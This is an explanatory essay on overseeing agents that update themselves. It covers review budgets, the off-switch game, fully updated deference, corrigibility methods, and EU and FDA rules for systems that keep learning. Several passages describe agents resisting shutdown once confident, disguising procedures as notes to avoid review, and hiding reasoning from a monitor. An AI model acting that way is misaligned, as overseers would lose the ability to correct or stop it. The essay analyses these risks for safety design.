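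Limiting how widely a lesson is shared reduces the damage from faults the tests miss. If an agent uses a faulty lesson 20 times a day and nobody notices for 14 days, it will have used the lesson 280 times. Fifty agents using it at the same rate would bring the total to 14,000. A new lesson could start with one person or one kind of task and spread to a team only after it has worked there for a while. Public skill libraries rarely enforce such a wait. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw's library grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of launch, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

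### Where to spend the review time

In this invented example, an agent makes 200 updates a week, four of them harmful. Each review takes five minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful updates they review. Thirty of the 200 updates are new tools, including three of the four harmful ones.

| What people review | Time per week | Harmful updates caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 hours | 0 |
| The 30 new tools | 2.5 hours | 2.4 |
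| The tools, by two people separately | 5 hours | 2.9 |
| All 200 updates | 16.7 hours | 3.2 |

Reviewing only the tools takes 15% of the time needed to review every update and catches three-quarters as many harmful ones. Reviewing the other 170 updates would take another 14.2 hours and catch 0.8 more harmful updates, or one every 17.7 hours. Having a second person check the tools catches more per hour, provided that the two reviewers don't overlook the same things.

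Full review may do even worse than the table suggests. Of the 200 updates, 196 are harmless, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything for two working days is likely to start skimming. If their catch rate fell below 60%, they would catch fewer harmful updates by reading all 200 than by reading only the 30 tools carefully.

The result depends on knowing where the harmful updates are. If the four harmful updates were spread evenly over all 200, only 0.6 of them would be in tools, and reviewers would catch about 0.5 in the 2.5 hours. In the SEABench experiment, tools and skills led to the most failures, but standing instructions and memory led to nearly as many, so assuming that three out of four harmful updates are in tools may be optimistic. Randomly checking the remaining updates would slowly show whether the pattern still held. Checking 17 of the 170 each week would take 85 minutes and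 catch a harmful one about every three months.

An agent rewarded in training for completing tasks might also learn to avoid review. If people often reject its tools but never read its notes, it could start writing procedures as notes, much as Composer's invalid tool calls kept its failures out of the training data. The software should therefore sort updates by what they can do rather than by what the agent calls them.

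A more general rule compares the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that an update is harmful, $n$ the number of times the agent will use it before anyone notices, $h$ the harm from each use, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it and $c$ the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile when

$$p \times n \times h \times d > c$$

In the example, one tool in ten is harmful. If a bad tool would run 200 times and waste ten minutes each time, reviewing a tool saves 0.1 × 200 × 10 × 0.8 = 160 minutes on average, far more than the five minutes the review takes. Only one in 170 of the other updates is harmful. If a bad note would affect ten tasks before its user noticed, reviewing a note saves about half a minute. The same note would be worth reviewing if it were going to 50 agents.

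### The off-switch game

Review would matter less if an agent asked for correction whenever it might be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent has a reason to ask if it is trying to do what people want and is unsure what that is.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then lets it go ahead or switches it off. If $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

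$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, because the person then blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. They also prove that, with such a person, $\Delta$ is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain the action is good.

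But people make mistakes, so the benefit of waiting for their approval depends on how sure the robot is. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, the expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, where the first term comes from good actions the person allows and the second from bad actions the person allows by mistake.

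| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

With these stakes, the robot defers only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong. At 99% confidence, nearly all of the loss from deferring comes from the person mistakenly blocking good actions.

An agent that learns on the job can pass this point quickly. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that an action is good and consults two independent teachers, each right 80% of the time, who both say that it is. Each answer multiplies the odds by four, from 1.5 to 6 and then to 24, which raises the agent's confidence to 96%. Acting at once is now worth 9.2 and deferring 9.1, so the agent no longer has a reason to wait for approval. Learning can therefore reduce an agent's incentive to defer.

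The robot regains its incentive to defer when the stakes are higher. If a bad action did 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, the robot would defer until it was about 99.95% confident that the action was good. This incentive therefore protects better against disasters than against everyday mistakes, as long as the robot knows which actions could be disastrous.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch a robot off. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off button. They also show that designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because past a certain level, extra uncertainty makes it less useful. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

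*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which asking a person first is worthwhile only if their answers are very reliable. An assistant wants to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, but if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. An answer could be misleading because Alice lies or is mistaken about her own wishes, or because the assistant mishears her.

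Neth argues that an assistant that treats every answer as truthful would have a poor model of people and would do badly at any job that involves negotiation. Neth also questions the assumption that agents will always value more information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may sometimes prefer not to learn, because new evidence can mislead it.

All of this assumes that the agent calculates expected values. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to it. Whether a language model accepts correction probably depends more on its training than on any such calculation.

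### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what people want, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, use them to learn what people want, and then decide for itself. An agent that takes labels from co-workers, documents and other agents has many such sources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as depending on where the agent gets its information as well as on its calibration.

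Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be the right one. If it acts now on a compromise between them, it expects a result worth 4. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves, it expects 6, because people know which goal that is. It therefore prefers shutdown to acting on the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. If it expects 9 from this, it will resist shutdown even while it is uncertain, because it expects to learn the right goal later.

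Arbital argues that making the agent believe it can never find out the right goal would remove its reason to defer to people. The agent defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and if that is so, it can learn the goal by watching them. An agent that could never resolve its uncertainty would pursue the average of the possible goals as if it were certain.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want is right to refuse a mistaken order, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. On this view, the danger comes from an agent that starts with the wrong range of possible goals or misreads the evidence, rather than from a lack of deference. The reply is sound but incomplete, because people want an off switch mainly in case one of those errors has occurred. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated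 Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to reconsider the paperclips.

Another reply is that agents will not finish learning human values for a long time, so they will keep some motive to defer while researchers improve the methods. This is more convincing for human values as a whole than for a single decision at work. In the example above, the agent stopped waiting for approval after two answers.

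### Making acceptance part of the goal

Other researchers try to make an agent accept correction without relying on its uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for changing almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it has no reason to resist updates.

Hudson's example is an agent that has to reach a target by crossing a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It could first press a button that disables such requests. The method lets the agent refuse any request at no cost, so it has no reason to make the detour to the button. It then scores each action by how well the agent would expect to do if it refused all updates, and adds a small bonus if the agent accepts them. With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the scores might be:

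| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request. It must also care only about the score of its current action, because planning for later scores would again give it a reason to protect its goal. In Hudson's grid experiments, agents resisted updates after standard training but not after training with the new method. Language models given the idea as an instruction in their prompt were much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. That experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

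Two of the method's conditions are difficult to meet for agents that learn from co-workers. The method covers updates that arrive through designated channels, so the owner has to say whose corrections count. It also doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding updates when doing so has no downside for the agent. Hudson recommends designing the system so that any interference has at least a small downside, but leaving an awkward detail out of a report may have none.

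*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats obedience to the off switch and other safety aims as separate objectives, so that good task performance can't make up for violating them. Its guarantees depend on how accurately the system learns each objective, so the hard part becomes collecting and checking the training data. An owner who can't verify that accuracy still needs the log, the rollback and the reviewer.

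### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An agent that books delivery charges probably isn't high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

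Under Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 43*, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption exists because systems that keep learning would be almost impossible to sell if every update counted as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that the exemption covers systems that automatically adapt "how functions are carried out".

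That wording suits a system that learns new phrasings for commands it already knows, but it suits self-directed learning much less well because a provider can hardly describe in advance what an agent will choose to learn or which tools it will write. A provider could instead describe limits, such as topics, permitted teachers and tests each update must pass. It is unclear how broad such a description could be before it no longer counted as determining the changes.

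*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, adds that a system can become high-risk when someone starts using it for a high-risk purpose, and that an agent's intended purpose is harder to determine. An AI office assistant that taught itself to rank job applications might become high-risk without anyone deciding that it should.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If a hiring agent recommends mostly young applicants, for example, the company will hire mostly young people, and the agent will then learn from their success at work that young applicants are the better choice. Other articles require automatic logs over the system's lifetime and a person who can override or stop it,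 but they don't require anyone to approve each update. The Act also requires monitoring after sale, which a recital in the AI Act Explorer describes as key to dealing promptly with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, less than a week before many were due to start. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The first, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

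Medical devices fall under two sets of EU rules. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two apply together when a device keeps learning after it is sold.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

American law has a more developed version of the same idea. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

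Under the guidance for AI devices that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, including whether the software will make them automatically. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a plan might let a program that reads X-rays retrain on images from a new make of scanner, if the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. If it finds 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

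The FDA, like the EU, approves a range of changes in advance instead of reviewing each update. The owner of an office agent could voluntarily write a similar plan. It might let the accounts agent store tax rules from two named bookkeepers if the rules agree with last year's invoices, and send everything else to a person. Such a plan reduces reviews, but it also removes much of the appeal of self-directed learning, because the agent can no longer follow up on something nobody foresaw.

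### Whether safety work has to come first

Sheth and colleagues think researchers need to address the risks before such agents are widely used. They write about open-ended AI systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. They regard agents with lasting memory as partway between fixed models and fully open-ended systems.

Their central argument is a formal version of the objection that updates make safety tests outdated. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer, with what they know at time $t$, expects from an output $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most they would accept. An early output $A_{t'}$ can pass while a later one $A_{t^*}$ fails:

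$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon, \qquad t < t' < t^*$$

If a system never stops producing new things, some of its later outputs will always be harder to predict than the ones people tested. These outputs will surprise people but won't necessarily harm them. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness alone. The argument is also stronger for some agents than for others. A robot that has learned 500 guests' faces will do something very similar with the next one, whereas an agent that writes its own tools may do something that nobody has tested.

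They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two worsens the third. They support this with examples, such as OpenClaw's fast-growing skill library, rather than measurements. The weekly review example partly fits the claim, since an agent that wrote 60 tools a week instead of 30 would need twice the review time for the same protection. But better automatic tests could make the trade-off less strict than they suggest.

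Their proposals are close to the measures above. Cheap monitors would check every output and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. Safety tests would develop along with the agent, and budgets would limit how much the agent could change at each step. For example, an owner with 2.5 hours a week for reviews could cap the agent at 30 new tools.

Behdin and colleagues worry instead about agents that stop learning, but their argument depends on a reward signal that can leave out some harms. In SEABench, accurate feedback on completed tasks didn't prevent unsafe behaviour.

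The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues write that they don't want to broadly constrain the development of open-ended AI. They ask policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, but their call for action doesn't include criteria for passing. Behdin and colleagues quote Lyft's engineers as saying "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

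Lyft's system had much less freedom than a personal agent. It continually updated its estimates of the value of each match between a driver and a passenger, but engineers had fixed what it estimated and how it could use the estimates. Its success is good evidence for letting an agent update itself within similar limits without approval for each update. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can add tools or rewrite their own instructions. The OpenClaw incidents are a closer comparison for those agents.
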